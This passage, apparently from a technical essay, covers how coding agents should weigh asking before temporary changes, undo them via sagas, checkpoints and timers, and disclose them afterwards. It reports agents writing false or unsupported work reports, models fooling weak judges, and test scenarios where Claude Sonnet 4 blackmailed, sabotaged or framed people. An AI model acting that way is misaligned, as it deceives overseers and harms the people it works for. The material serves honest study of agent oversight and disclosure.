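Skipping a test in a private copy of the project rarely causes trouble. If the chance of trouble is 0.001, the loss is $100, and the developer would catch half of the bad skips, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.001 × $100, or $0.05. That is far less than the $2 it costs to ask. Even if the developer caught every bad skip, asking would be worth only $0.10.

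Stashing unsaved work is riskier. If a stash has a 0.02 chance of causing a $400 loss, the expected loss is $8. If the developer would stop half of bad stashes, asking is worth $4, which is more than the $2 cost of interrupting, so the agent should ask. But if the developer habitually approves requests and would stop only one bad stash in ten, asking is worth $0.80, and the agent should not interrupt. Asking is worthwhile if the developer would stop at least a quarter of bad stashes ($2 ÷ $8).

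For the rate limit, suppose again that others read the setting six times an hour and that one read in ten changes what the reader does. A four-minute change then has about a 4% chance of causing trouble. Suppose the average loss when it does is $1,000.

| Temporary change | Expected loss, *p* × *L* | Value of a question if *e* = 0.5 | Value if *e* = 0.1 | Ask, at $2 a question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
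| Skipping a test in a private copy | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.01 | No |
| Stashing unsaved work | $8 | $4 | $0.80 | Only if the developer reads the question |
| Switching off a shared rate limit | $40 | $20 | $4 | Yes |

The value of asking about the rate limit depends on whom the agent asks. A developer who doesn't know about the import script might stop only one bad change in 50, so asking them would be worth $0.80. Asking the server team, which may know who uses the server, could be worth $20.

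The formula also treats each question separately, although one question can make the next less useful. Suppose the agent asks ten questions about skipped tests for every question about a stash. The ten extra questions cost $20 and are worth at most $0.50. If the developer gets used to clicking "yes" without reading, the question about the stash also loses $3.20 of its $4 value.

A designer can use the same method for announcements and reports. Suppose an announcement takes ten cents' worth of attention to read, and a developer who is watching would stop a fifth of bad stashes. The announcement is then worth $1.60, or $1.50 more than silence once the ten cents is subtracted. Compared with silence, a question is $2 better if the developer reads it carefully and $1.20 worse if they approve it out of habit. So if people have stopped reading prompts, an agent may protect them better by announcing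 the stash than by asking about it.

Reporting a change afterwards can still reduce the loss. A developer told that the agent moved their edits can check that everything came back, and look in the stash if a file is missing. If these checks avoided a tenth of the expected loss, the report would be worth $0.80.

### Problems with the inputs

An agent applying this rule has to estimate the chance of trouble itself. If it thinks a stash goes wrong one time in 200 when the true rate is one in 50, it will value the question at $1 and won't ask. An overconfident agent therefore asks less often when its estimates most need checking. A designer could use past incidents to set a minimum estimate for each type of change, which the agent can't go below.

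An agent that estimates the average loss from a handful of ordinary cases can also miss rare disasters. Suppose that 99 out of 100 bad stashes cost $400 each, but one loses the only copy of a week's work and costs $20,000. The average loss is $596, but an agent that saw only the ordinary cases would estimate $400.

The cost of asking varies too. If the developer has gone to lunch, asking may delay the answer by an hour. If that delay costs $20, then by the formula the agent should stash the changes without asking. But the formula compares asking only with going ahead, and the agent usually has other options. Here, it could use a separate worktree instead. An agent should look for such an alternative before it calculates whether to ask.

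### Why the rule is incomplete if consent is owed

Suppose the agent could restore the rate limit perfectly and knew that nobody would read it in the meantime. There would be no chance of trouble, so asking would have no benefit and the agent would never ask. On Ripstein's view, this is the wrong result, because the agent would still be using the server team's property for a purpose the team hadn't chosen.

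They would also object to the role of *e*. Under the rule, asking is useful only for stopping bad changes, so if the server team would always say yes, *e* is zero and there is no reason to ask. But on Ripstein's view, the agent should ask because the decision belongs to the team, even if the team would always agree.

A designer could try to repair the rule by adding a term, *W*, for the wrong of acting without the owner's permission. The agent would then ask when *e* × *p* × *L* + *W* exceeds *c*. This makes the agent ask more often, but it still allows the agent to override the owner whenever asking is burdensome enough. Someone who thinks the owner has a right to decide would not accept that the owner loses that right by being busy.

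People who think an action is wrong only if it causes harm can fairly reply that most owners don't want to be asked about every trivial change. Defenders of consent can agree, because these owners can give standing permission. If the server team spends ten minutes, or $10 worth of time, writing conditions that cover 200 changes, permission costs $0.05 per change. The agent then doesn't have to guess what the team would allow, because the team has already decided.

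The agent can therefore combine the two views in one procedure if it applies them in the right order. It should first check whether the change falls outside the user's implied authority because it affects a third party's property, overrides an express wish or removes a protection. If so, the agent needs the owner's permission, whatever the result of the formula. The formula is useful for the remaining changes, where the user has left the method to the agent and the only question is whether an interruption is worthwhile.

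Sometimes the agent can't tell who owns a setting. The 2025 Model Spec made inaction the default for models when two root rules conflict, and a similar default makes sense here. The agent can leave the setting alone and tell the developer what it would need to change and why.

### Assigning changes to the four courses

The table applies this procedure to the running example and some related changes, assuming that the agent has already looked for a way to avoid the change. If an owner has given standing permission, the agent follows the terms of that permission instead of the course shown in the table.

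| Temporary change | Course | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off the rate limit on a shared server | Ask the server team first | The limit isn't the developer's to change, and people who depend on it can't see that it is off |
| Pausing an event log or a safety monitor | Ask whoever is responsible for it first | Switching it back on doesn't recover what it missed |
| Stashing edits in a project that forbids stashing | Ask first | A plan to restore the edits doesn't lift the ban |
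| Stashing the developer's edits while they are present and get few prompts | Ask first | The loss could be large, and they will probably read the question |
| The same stash when the developer approves every prompt without reading | Announce and proceed, then confirm that the edits are back | A prompt would interrupt them without catching many mistakes |
| The same stash while the developer is away | Ask and wait | Nobody would see an announcement, and the developer might return to find the work missing |
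| Lowering a rate limit to prevent an imminent crash when the server team doesn't answer | Announce to the team and proceed | Waiting would allow the damage, and the team needs to know at once |
| Skipping a test in a folder that only the developer uses | Report afterwards, in a clause of the answer | The expected loss is a few cents, but the developer should know if a test result left something out |
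| Changing a setting in a copy that the agent made and will delete | Say nothing, and leave the record to the event log | The agent changed nothing that anyone else owns or relies on |
| Passing an option to a single command that affects only its own output | Say nothing | The option ends with the command, so there is nothing to restore |

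## Making the change so that it is undone

Whether the agent asks first or reports afterwards, it still has to undo the change. Agents sometimes forget, and some sessions crash before the agent can undo it. The safest approach is to work on a copy. If that isn't possible, the agent can prepare the steps for undoing the change before it makes it, and have a separate program run them if the agent stops.

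### Working on a copy

In the running example, the agent could run the failing test in a Git worktree (a second project folder) and leave the developer's edits where they are. If the session crashed, the morning's work would still be intact, though the developer might have a spare folder to delete.

A worktree has the committed files but not the ones that Git ignores, which often include installed packages and `.env` files. A test may fail there because a package is missing, and the agent could mistake this for the original fault. A worktree also doesn't copy the memory of running programs, as *DeltaBox* (2026) notes. *Returning to Development States* (2026) lists other things that coding agents change as they work, including databases, configuration and services.

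A container covers more, because it has its own files, packages and running programs. The agent can start a private copy of the server in a container, switch off that copy's rate limit, and connect it to a test database with made-up records. Before starting the copy, the agent should check the addresses and passwords in the copied settings, because the private server will write to the shared database if they still point there.

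If the fault appears only on the shared server, the agent has to ask the server team for permission to change the real setting.

### Changing the shared setting

Suppose the server team agrees that the agent may switch off the rate limit for up to ten minutes. The agent should then:

1. save the current value;
2. write down how to restore it and who owns it;
3. set a timer that will restore it even if the agent stops;
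4. change the setting;
5. run the test;
6. check that nobody else has changed the setting in the meantime;
7. restore the old value;
8. compare the result with what it saved.

The first three steps come before the change because a crash could otherwise leave the limit off with no record of its old value. Gray describes a database recording the time of each action, the type of operation, the thing changed, and the old and new values. This record has to survive the failure. An agent's conversation is a poor place to keep it, because software such as Cursor may condense a long conversation and lose the details.

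In the pseudocode below, `swap` changes a setting only if it still has the expected value.

```
old = read("rate_limit")                  # 100
note = {old: old, owner: "server team"}
save(note)                                # on the server's disk
set_timer(10 minutes, restore, note)      # runs without the agent

if swap("rate_limit", from: old, to: "off"):
    run_test()
    restore(note)
else:
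    cancel_timer(note)                    # somebody changed it first

restore(note):
    swap("rate_limit", from: "off", to: note.old)
    if file_and_server_both_use(note.old):
        cancel_timer(note)
    else:
        keep(note)
        alert(note.owner)
```

Suppose the agent sets the timer at 12:00, switches the limit off at 12:01 and crashes at 12:03. At 12:10 the timer runs `restore`, which checks that the limit is still off and sets it back to 100. The limit has been off for nine minutes instead of the planned four. If others read the setting six times an hour, the chance that somebody reads the changed value rises from 33% to 59%. Without the timer, the limit would stay off until somebody noticed.

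The agent might also crash before it makes the change, or after it restores the limit but before it cancels the timer. In both cases `restore` finds a limit of 100 and leaves it alone. Gray calls an undo like this restartable, meaning it does no damage if it runs again. This matters most when the crash happens during the restoration.

The timer has to run on the server, because one inside the agent's session would stop when the session did. Some network routers have a timer like this, which restores the old settings after a few minutes unless the engineer confirms the new ones, in case a mistake has cut off the engineer's connection. A scheduled job on the server is also a change to the team's property, so the agent should mention it when it asks for permission. If the test needs longer than ten minutes, the agent should ask for more time instead of resetting the timer itself.

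The check for other people's edits has two weaknesses. A plain text file has no built-in `swap`, so somebody could edit it between the agent's check and its write. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for designers of cloud software, suggests putting a short, time-limited lock on each resource and finishing before the lock expires. That only works if everyone who edits the file respects the lock. The check also misses any decision that leaves the value unchanged. If the server team decides at 12:05 to keep the limit off for its own load test, the timer will switch the limit back on five minutes later. A comment beside the setting with the expiry time and a contact would warn the team.

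For the final comparison, the agent should check the running server as well as the file, since the server may not have loaded the restored value. If the limit is 100 requests a minute, the agent could send 101 and confirm that the server rejects the last one.

If the agent has to use a stash, it should restore the edits with `git stash apply --index`, which keeps the stored copy, and compare the files before anyone deletes that copy. `git stash pop` normally deletes the copy as soon as it restores the edits.

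### Rollback for longer tasks

Locks suit short changes but not tasks that run for hours. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed this problem in databases, where long transactions delayed shorter and more common ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. Either every step finishes, or the system runs compensating steps to make up for the steps that finished.

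If a saga has *n* steps and only the first *j* succeed, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

where each C is the compensating step for the T with the same number. As Salem (2009), in *Sagas*, an encyclopedia entry, explains, others can see the effects of each step as soon as it finishes, which may be long before the saga ends. A saga therefore gives up the isolation that a single transaction provides.

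Suppose the fault appears only when the shared test server has thousands of orders, and the server team approves this plan:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Switch off the rate limit | Set it back to 100 requests a minute |
| 2 | Add 3,000 test orders, one request each | Delete those 3,000 orders by number |
| 3 | Start a debugging version of the server | Return to the normal version |

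The third step fails because the debugging version won't start. The normal version keeps running, so the agent has nothing to undo from that step. It deletes the test orders before restoring the limit, because deleting all 3,000 at the restored limit of 100 a minute would take half an hour.

Reverse order isn't always best. Microsoft recommends first undoing changes to whatever is most sensitive to errors. If a runaway script were flooding the server, the agent should restore the limit immediately, even though the deletion would then be slow.

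Even a successful rollback may leave traces. A sales report that a colleague ran before the rollback will include the test orders, and the next real order may get a number 3,000 higher than it otherwise would.

The rollback would fail altogether if the server had emailed a confirmation for each order. Gray calls actions like this "real", meaning they can't be undone, and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray added drilling a hole in a piece of metal. Gray's solution is to put real actions on a list and carry them out only after everything else has succeeded. The server would hold the 3,000 emails and discard them when step 3 failed.

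### Sagas and undo for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its main example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and book a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the flight home. If the last booking fails, the system can cancel the earlier ones and replan the affected part of the trip. To do this, it records confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and which bookings depend on which. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, so cancelling compensates for the booking rather than restoring the original state.

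The system keeps its records outside the models because a model can lose track of completed steps, and then it can't be relied on to reverse them. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a traffic alert arrives at 1 pm, when a driver called Pat has already reached the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat set off for the airport at 1 pm. The tests used models from early 2025 on four planning problems, and Chang and Geng report no success rate for rollback.

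Kang and colleagues tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's method on the simulated customer-service tasks they used for POLAR. Average task scores rose for four of the six models on the airline tasks but fell for five of the six on the shop tasks. This is weak evidence about SagaLLM itself, because they didn't verify that their version reproduced the original.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs failures in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it. The system measures how bad a state *s* is by its severity:

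µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. STRATUS keeps a repair if severity is no higher afterwards than before. Otherwise the undo agent uses a list of the commands to undo them, starting with the latest.

STRATUS has three rules meant to make undoing changes reliable. It refuses any command that has no undo, and replaces file deletions with moves to a backup. Only one agent can make changes at a time. A single repair can contain at most 20 commands.

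With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt and retry, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. This is fairly good evidence that undoing makes further attempts more useful, although the sample is small and the model is old. Undoing and retrying also took longer, averaging 13.5 minutes per problem compared with 1.2 minutes for a single attempt. A later review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), rates this benchmark evidence below reports from systems in production use.

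STRATUS's guarantee doesn't cover what happens while a change is in progress. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate values hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers would still have been using the service when severity was 22. The guarantee also assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system.

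An agent also has to know which of its steps succeeded. If the connection drops just after a server makes a change, the agent may get an error for a step that worked. *UndoBench* (2026) tested two models in this situation. Gemini recovered in about 21% of cases and GLM-5.2 in about 22%, which were 60 and 55 percentage points below their usual success rates on the tasks. The margins of error for these two recovery rates ran from almost zero to more than 40%. When repeating a call had no further effect, both models recovered in about 33% of cases.

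In a simulated shop where tool calls had a 30% chance of failing, *Atomix* completed 57% of 30 tasks without leftovers or duplicated effects. The alternatives, including a plain saga, completed at most 7%.

A system also needs a rule for actions with no known undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that records each tool call as pending before making it, so a record exists even if the call never returns. But if the system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. STRATUS's refusal is a much safer default for an agent that works on other people's settings.

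Measurements like these are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* found rollback in 27 of the 435 items it surveyed, and almost no attempts to measure how well recovery worked. It recommends that researchers deliberately cause failures, then record how often the system recovers, how much it loses and what resources recovery takes.

### Checkpoints in coding tools

Many coding tools save checkpoints, which let users return to an earlier state. Claude Code makes one before each user prompt. According to Anthropic, it keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes the snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

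A rewind restores only files that the agent changed with its file-editing tools. It does not undo changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). It also skips linked files, which can appear under several names or locations, and the user gets a warning when this happens. It normally does not undo edits by the developer or another session unless they are to the same files.

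In the running example, a rewind would remove the skip from the second test if the agent had added it with an editing tool. It would not reverse `git stash`, which is a shell command, or a rate-limit change the agent made by logging in to the server. Since the developer wrote only one prompt, the only checkpoint would be from before the agent started work. Anthropic advises developers to keep using Git alongside checkpoints.

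Researchers have built checkpoints that capture more. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the project files and the agent's conversation, but not running programs. E2B, a service that gives each agent a virtual machine (a simulated computer), saves the whole machine, including its memory. *Planarian* (2026) saves both the files and the running programs. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it also records compensating actions to counteract changes to remote systems, but this works only if those actions exist and succeed.

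| Method | What it restores | What it leaves out | Average time to save and restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's rewind | Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Shell changes, most subagents' edits, linked files | Not published |
| RippleCP | Project files and the agent's conversation | Running programs | 4.4 seconds and 9.7 seconds |
| E2B, as measured in DeltaBox | The whole virtual machine | Outside services | 1.1 seconds and 0.4 seconds |
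| Planarian | Files, running programs and some remote changes | Remote changes with no working compensation | Not comparable |

A checkpoint that takes a few seconds can protect a morning's work, so speed is rarely a good reason to skip it. The bigger problem is that a checkpoint doesn't cover everything the agent does. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that restoring an agent's checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has already done on outside services. They note that Google's documentation for its own agent toolkit contains the same warning. A restored agent may also not remember changing the rate limit, so the record of that change has to be kept where restoring the checkpoint won't erase it.

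An agent can avoid this by holding changes back, as Gray proposed for real actions. *Cordon* (2026) keeps an agent's effects in a staging area and discards them if the task fails. In 15 trials, the median rollback took about four milliseconds. Staging changes wouldn't help with the shared rate limit, because the test needs the limit to be off while it runs.

### When restoration fails

The undo may fail because the agent has lost permission to edit the file, the server fails to restart, or somebody has since changed the setting. A compensating action can fail too. Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of a bank that tries to reverse a mistaken payment after the account holder has withdrawn the money.

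If the error looks temporary, such as a dropped connection, and the undo is restartable, the agent can try again a few times. If the undo still fails, the agent should stop, keep the saved copy and tell the owner at once.

An agent that stops leaves the original task unfinished and doesn't improvise a repair. STRATUS gained little from retrying in the state a failed attempt had left. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the same recovery measure can rescue some runs and disrupt others. An improvised repair to the rate limit would also be a new change the server team hadn't approved.

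The agent should keep everything that could help a person finish the job, including the old value, the stash and the record of its commands. It shouldn't delete any of this to leave a clean folder.

The agent should send the message to the server team as well as the developer, without waiting for its final answer, because the server is unprotected until somebody acts. Microsoft recommends that such alerts explain the reason for the failure in detail. Here, the agent would report that the limit has been off since 12:01, that the file again contains 100 but the server hasn't loaded it, and that it isn't allowed to restart the server. It should also say where it saved the record. If the team might be hard to reach, the agent can agree on a fallback, such as shutting down the test server, when it first asks for permission.

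Similarly, Gray's last resort for a compensating step was to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admitted this might not seem very satisfying, but thought it better than an entirely manual process because the system would still have a record of what it had done and what remained to be undone.

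## Training an agent to disclose temporary changes

An agent that fails to restore a setting has an obvious reason to tell somebody. But suppose an agent stashes a developer's changes while investigating a failing test, then restores them as planned. A closing message that only explains the test failure looks complete, and the developer has no reason to ask about the stash. Designers who want agents to mention temporary changes they have undone will probably have to train them to, because ordinary training may reward agents for leaving them out.

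### What a disclosure should contain

A good disclosure lets the developer decide whether to do anything about the change. The agent should state:

- what it changed;
- why;
- when the change began and ended;
- who might have relied on the old state in the meantime;
- whether it checked the restoration, and how;
- what remains, such as a backup copy.

A poor closing message for the running example might read:

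> The test fails because the date parser ignores time zones. I made a few temporary changes while investigating, and everything is back to normal.

The developer learns that something happened but not what to check. "Back to normal" could mean that the agent compared the files with saved copies, or only that it ran the commands to restore them. If the server team had agreed to the rate limit change, a better message would be:

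> The test fails because the date parser ignores time zones. I made three temporary changes to find this:
>
> - I stashed your uncommitted edits from 12:01 to 12:09 to test the last commit. All seven files match the copies I saved, and the same edits are staged. I kept the stash as a backup.
> - With the server team's agreement, I switched off the test server's rate limit from 12:03 to 12:07 because my test was hitting it. I checked that the server is enforcing 100 requests a minute again. The server may have been slow for other users during that time, and I have told the team.
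> - I skipped `test_export` in your folder for two minutes. It runs again.

The skipped test gets the least space because the developer has the least to check.

When an agent discloses a temporary change, the details matter more than the admission. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents work on 37 software issues and wrote questions about what had happened, such as which test scripts an agent had created. Language models then tried to answer from the agents' reports. In 99 cases where a report mentioned something without enough detail, adding another mention made no measurable difference. Adding evidence from the record of the agent's work raised scores by about 19 percentage points more than a mention alone. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the evidence knowing the right answers.

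### What closing messages leave out

Agents usually have the information that their reports lack. Xu and colleagues put the questions to the agents, which answered 93.6% correctly. A model that read the full record scored 92.7%, but one that read only the agents' reports scored 52.0%. Even at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the issue, readers of the reports scored 35 points lower than readers of the record.

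So developers could improve disclosure without training by having the harness prompt the agent, at the end of each task, to list what it changed and put back. Training would still help where the harness has no such prompt.

An agent's closing message has to leave out some actions, because a message covering all of them would be as long as the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions of real use. Agents took a median of 59 actions per session. Their closing messages made a median of four claims and referred, on average, to about 9% of the actions.

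The study's results on plans are more worrying for temporary changes. When agents departed from their stated plan, their closing messages tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. An agent that meant to restore the rate limit but got sidetracked might therefore report that it had restored it. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing. But the researchers also checked some claims by hand, and one of these was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had run no tests.

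*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). The reports came from developers who had chosen to log their sessions on public projects, so the rate may differ elsewhere. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. An agent could easily make the same mistake with the rate limit if it saw 100 in the settings file and didn't notice that the server hadn't loaded that value.

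Reassuring reports seem to need the most checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed to be finished. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where an agent admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that training that discourages such admissions would suppress some of the most reliable reports.

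None of these studies trained an agent to disclose changes it had undone, or measured how often agents disclose them. A designer would have to adapt methods researchers have tested on other kinds of honesty.

### A training set for disclosure

The training tasks should be ones in which a temporary change is useful, so that the agent has something to disclose. If every task called for the same disclosure, though, the agent could learn to add a stock sentence about stashing to every answer. To prevent this, a designer could write several versions of each task that differ in only one fact:

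| Version | What is different | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Nobody has made a rule about stashing | Stash if useful, restore, check, and report it |
| Standing permission | The project allows stashes of up to ten minutes if the agent reports them | Stash without asking, stay within ten minutes, and report it |
| Express prohibition | The developer has said to leave the edits alone | Use a separate worktree and leave the edits where they are |
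| Failed restoration | A simulated colleague edits one of the files during the stash | Keep the stash and begin the report with the problem |
| No change needed | The fault is visible in the code | Make no temporary change and report none |

Five versions of each of 200 tasks would give 1,000 training examples. The developer's question would be the same in all five, so the agent would have to look at the circumstances to get the disclosure right.

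Some restorations in training should fail without an error message. For example, a server could accept the restored settings file but not reload it, so the agent would find the problem only by testing the server. Without such cases, the agent might learn to assume that a restore command has worked whenever it finishes normally.

The training labels should come from the event log, because the training is meant to improve the agent's own account. If the log contains a stash at 12:01, a restore at 12:09, and no later comparison of the files, the label would be "restored, not checked". The agent's report would match that label if it said "I restored your edits but didn't compare the files", but not if it said "I confirmed that your edits are intact".

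The log can't supply every label. It records that the rate limit was off for four minutes, but not whether the server team would want to know or whether the agent's stated reason was the real one. People who understand the project would need to label who relies on each setting, though they could do this once per task, not per run.

### When silence earns more than disclosure

Suppose human or model graders score each answer during training and give 1 to an answer that solves the task. They prefer solutions without workarounds, so they subtract 0.2 if the agent discloses one, such as a temporary change. If the agent doesn't disclose it, they notice it with probability *q* and subtract *b* when they do.

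Disclosure then costs 0.2 every time, while silence costs *q* × *b* on average. Silence pays unless

*q* × *b* > 0.2

If graders catch one silent workaround in ten, *b* has to be more than 2, which means the agent loses more than the reward for two solved tasks each time they catch one.

| Chance of catching silence, *q* | Penalty needed, *b* |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | more than 4 |
| 0.1 | more than 2 |
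| 0.5 | more than 0.4 |
| 0.9 | more than about 0.22 |

For a change the agent has undone, *q* is likely to be low if the graders see only the closing message and the final files, because the files look the same as they did before the change.

Large penalties are risky if the detector makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares the claims in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With a penalty of 2, each false alarm would take away an honest agent's reward for two tasks. The researchers also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

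A detector of this kind would also miss omissions, because it checks only the claims in a report. If an agent never mentions the stash, the detector has no claim to check. To catch omissions, the grader has to find each temporary change in the log and check whether the report mentions it.

It would be better to remove the 0.2 penalty for disclosure. If the agent was allowed to make the change, the grader has no reason to mark it down. If the change was forbidden or careless, the grader can take off 0.2 whenever the log shows it, whether or not the agent mentions it, and take off a further *b* if the agent concealed it. If the grader finds 90% of undisclosed changes in the log, an agent that stays silent loses 0.9 × (0.2 + *b*) on average, while one that discloses loses 0.2, so a *b* of 0.03 is enough to make disclosure the better choice. The agent still loses 0.2 for stashing edits it was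 told to leave alone, so it doesn't learn that disclosure excuses acting without consent.

### Needless reports, avoided changes and unchecked claims

The agent should be rewarded for disclosing the changes that matter, with a small deduction for listing items the developer has no use for. If it instead received 0.05 for each change it disclosed, it could skip and restore ten unrelated tests, report them all and gain an extra 0.5. Even without making unnecessary changes, it might list every temporary file it created, and developers who stop reading long reports would miss the line about the rate limit.

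Reports can improve without getting longer. Xu and colleagues had a model that could see the full record rewrite reports at the same total length, and readers' scores rose by about eight points.

An agent may also learn to avoid temporary changes so that it has nothing to disclose. This is good if it uses a worktree instead, but sometimes there is no good substitute. Suppose that switching off the rate limit, with permission, would raise the chance of finding the fault from 60% to 75%. If finding the fault earns a reward of 1, the change adds 0.15 to the agent's expected reward, so a 0.2 deduction for a disclosed change would make it leave the limit on and fail more often. Graders would find its reports honest, but the agent would be less useful. To detect this, a designer should use tasks where a temporary change is allowed and clearly helps, and compare the agent's success rates before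 and after training.

The most dangerous result would be an agent that learns to write "restored and verified" because graders reward it. An owner who reads that phrase has less reason to inspect the system than one whose report doesn't mention a check. The grader should give credit for the phrase only if the log shows a suitable check after the restoration. For the rate limit, that means a test of the running server.

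Punishing false claims can teach an agent to hedge too much. An agent that always writes "I may not have restored everything" is never caught in a falsehood, but the developer then has to check everything. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluations with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too heavily hedged. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should score well for honesty.

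### Confessions in a separate report

OpenAI has tested a way to train models without penalizing honesty, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a second output, the confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

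OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. In the stash example, suppose the task is worth 1 and an honest confession is worth another 0.5. An agent that admits to the stash gets 1.5. An agent that hides it gets 1.5 if it fools the judge and 1 otherwise. Even if the judge catches only one lie in ten, lying earns 1.45 on average, which is less than the agent would get by confessing.

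OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model broke instructions half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

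In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, which got worse while their scores improved. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than making up a consistent story. The result is encouraging for disclosure because the judge will often be weaker than the agent.

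Confession training covers failures to follow instructions, but an agent that stashed some edits and restored them may not think it broke an instruction, so the request for a confession would have to ask about temporary changes explicitly. In most of the missed confessions, the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, so an agent that has forgotten about a stash probably won't confess to it.

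The third limitation is that the honesty reward doesn't affect the main answer, which is what the developer reads. A product would have to show the developer the confession as well. If developers then gave lower ratings to answers with awkward confessions, training on those ratings would reintroduce the 0.2 penalty.

OpenAI calls this work a proof of concept that used little data and computation. It also notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

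### Training by rules or by reasons

A designer also has to decide whether to teach the agent a fixed rule, such as "always report a stash of somebody else's edits", or the reason behind it, which is that people need to know when something they rely on was different for a while.

A rule is easier to check against the log, and it gives the agent less room to persuade itself that the developer wouldn't care. But no list of rules covers every case, and an agent that has learned to report `git stash` might copy the edits to another folder, restore the old files by hand and report nothing. An agent that understands the reason for disclosure should report either method, though it may misjudge what matters to people it knows little about.

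The best evidence for teaching an agent the reasons for good behavior comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

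A very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well as the largest of the earlier sets with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the principles Anthropic trains it on, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Training directly on situations like the test also gave a misleading impression of success, because it lowered the score on the test but not the rate of misbehaviour in separate audits. A designer who trained an agent on stashes and then tested it on stashes could be misled in the same way.

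The same approach could work for temporary changes. In a training conversation, a user might say they borrowed a colleague's test server for ten minutes and put everything back, then ask whether they should tell anyone. The AI would explain who might have noticed and what they would want to know. Researchers could then test whether an agent trained on such conversations discloses its own stashes more often.

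Training that reduces blackmail might not teach an agent to disclose temporary changes. Blackmail is a deliberate and serious wrong, whereas an agent may fail to mention a stash because it is writing a short summary. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a reward that encourages bad behaviour. If an agent earns 0.2 more reward for silence than for disclosure, good reasons to disclose may not be enough to outweigh the difference. They also compared reasons with examples, not with explicit rules.

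There is less evidence on rules. Kovalenko and Redchych taught small models fixed rules, which carried over only partly to new tools. That fits the worry about narrow rules, but the models were much smaller than Claude, and the researchers didn't test teaching them reasons.

Neither approach is sure to carry over to new situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved.

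Kutasov and colleagues got the best results by combining principles with examples of good behaviour. For disclosure, a designer could teach the agent the reasons and add a few firm rules where a mistake would be serious, such as always reporting a failed restoration, a disabled safeguard or a change to somebody's unsaved work. The designer should then test the agent with tools that weren't in its training set. For example, they could test an agent trained on Git and settings files on a browser task in which it logs a user out for a minute, or a cloud task in which it pauses a backup.

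## Auditing changes that leave no difference at the end

An organisation that uses an agent also needs to check whether the agent asks for consent, undoes its temporary changes and discloses them as it should during its work. The simplest audit compares the system before and after a task, but this can completely miss a change that the agent has undone.

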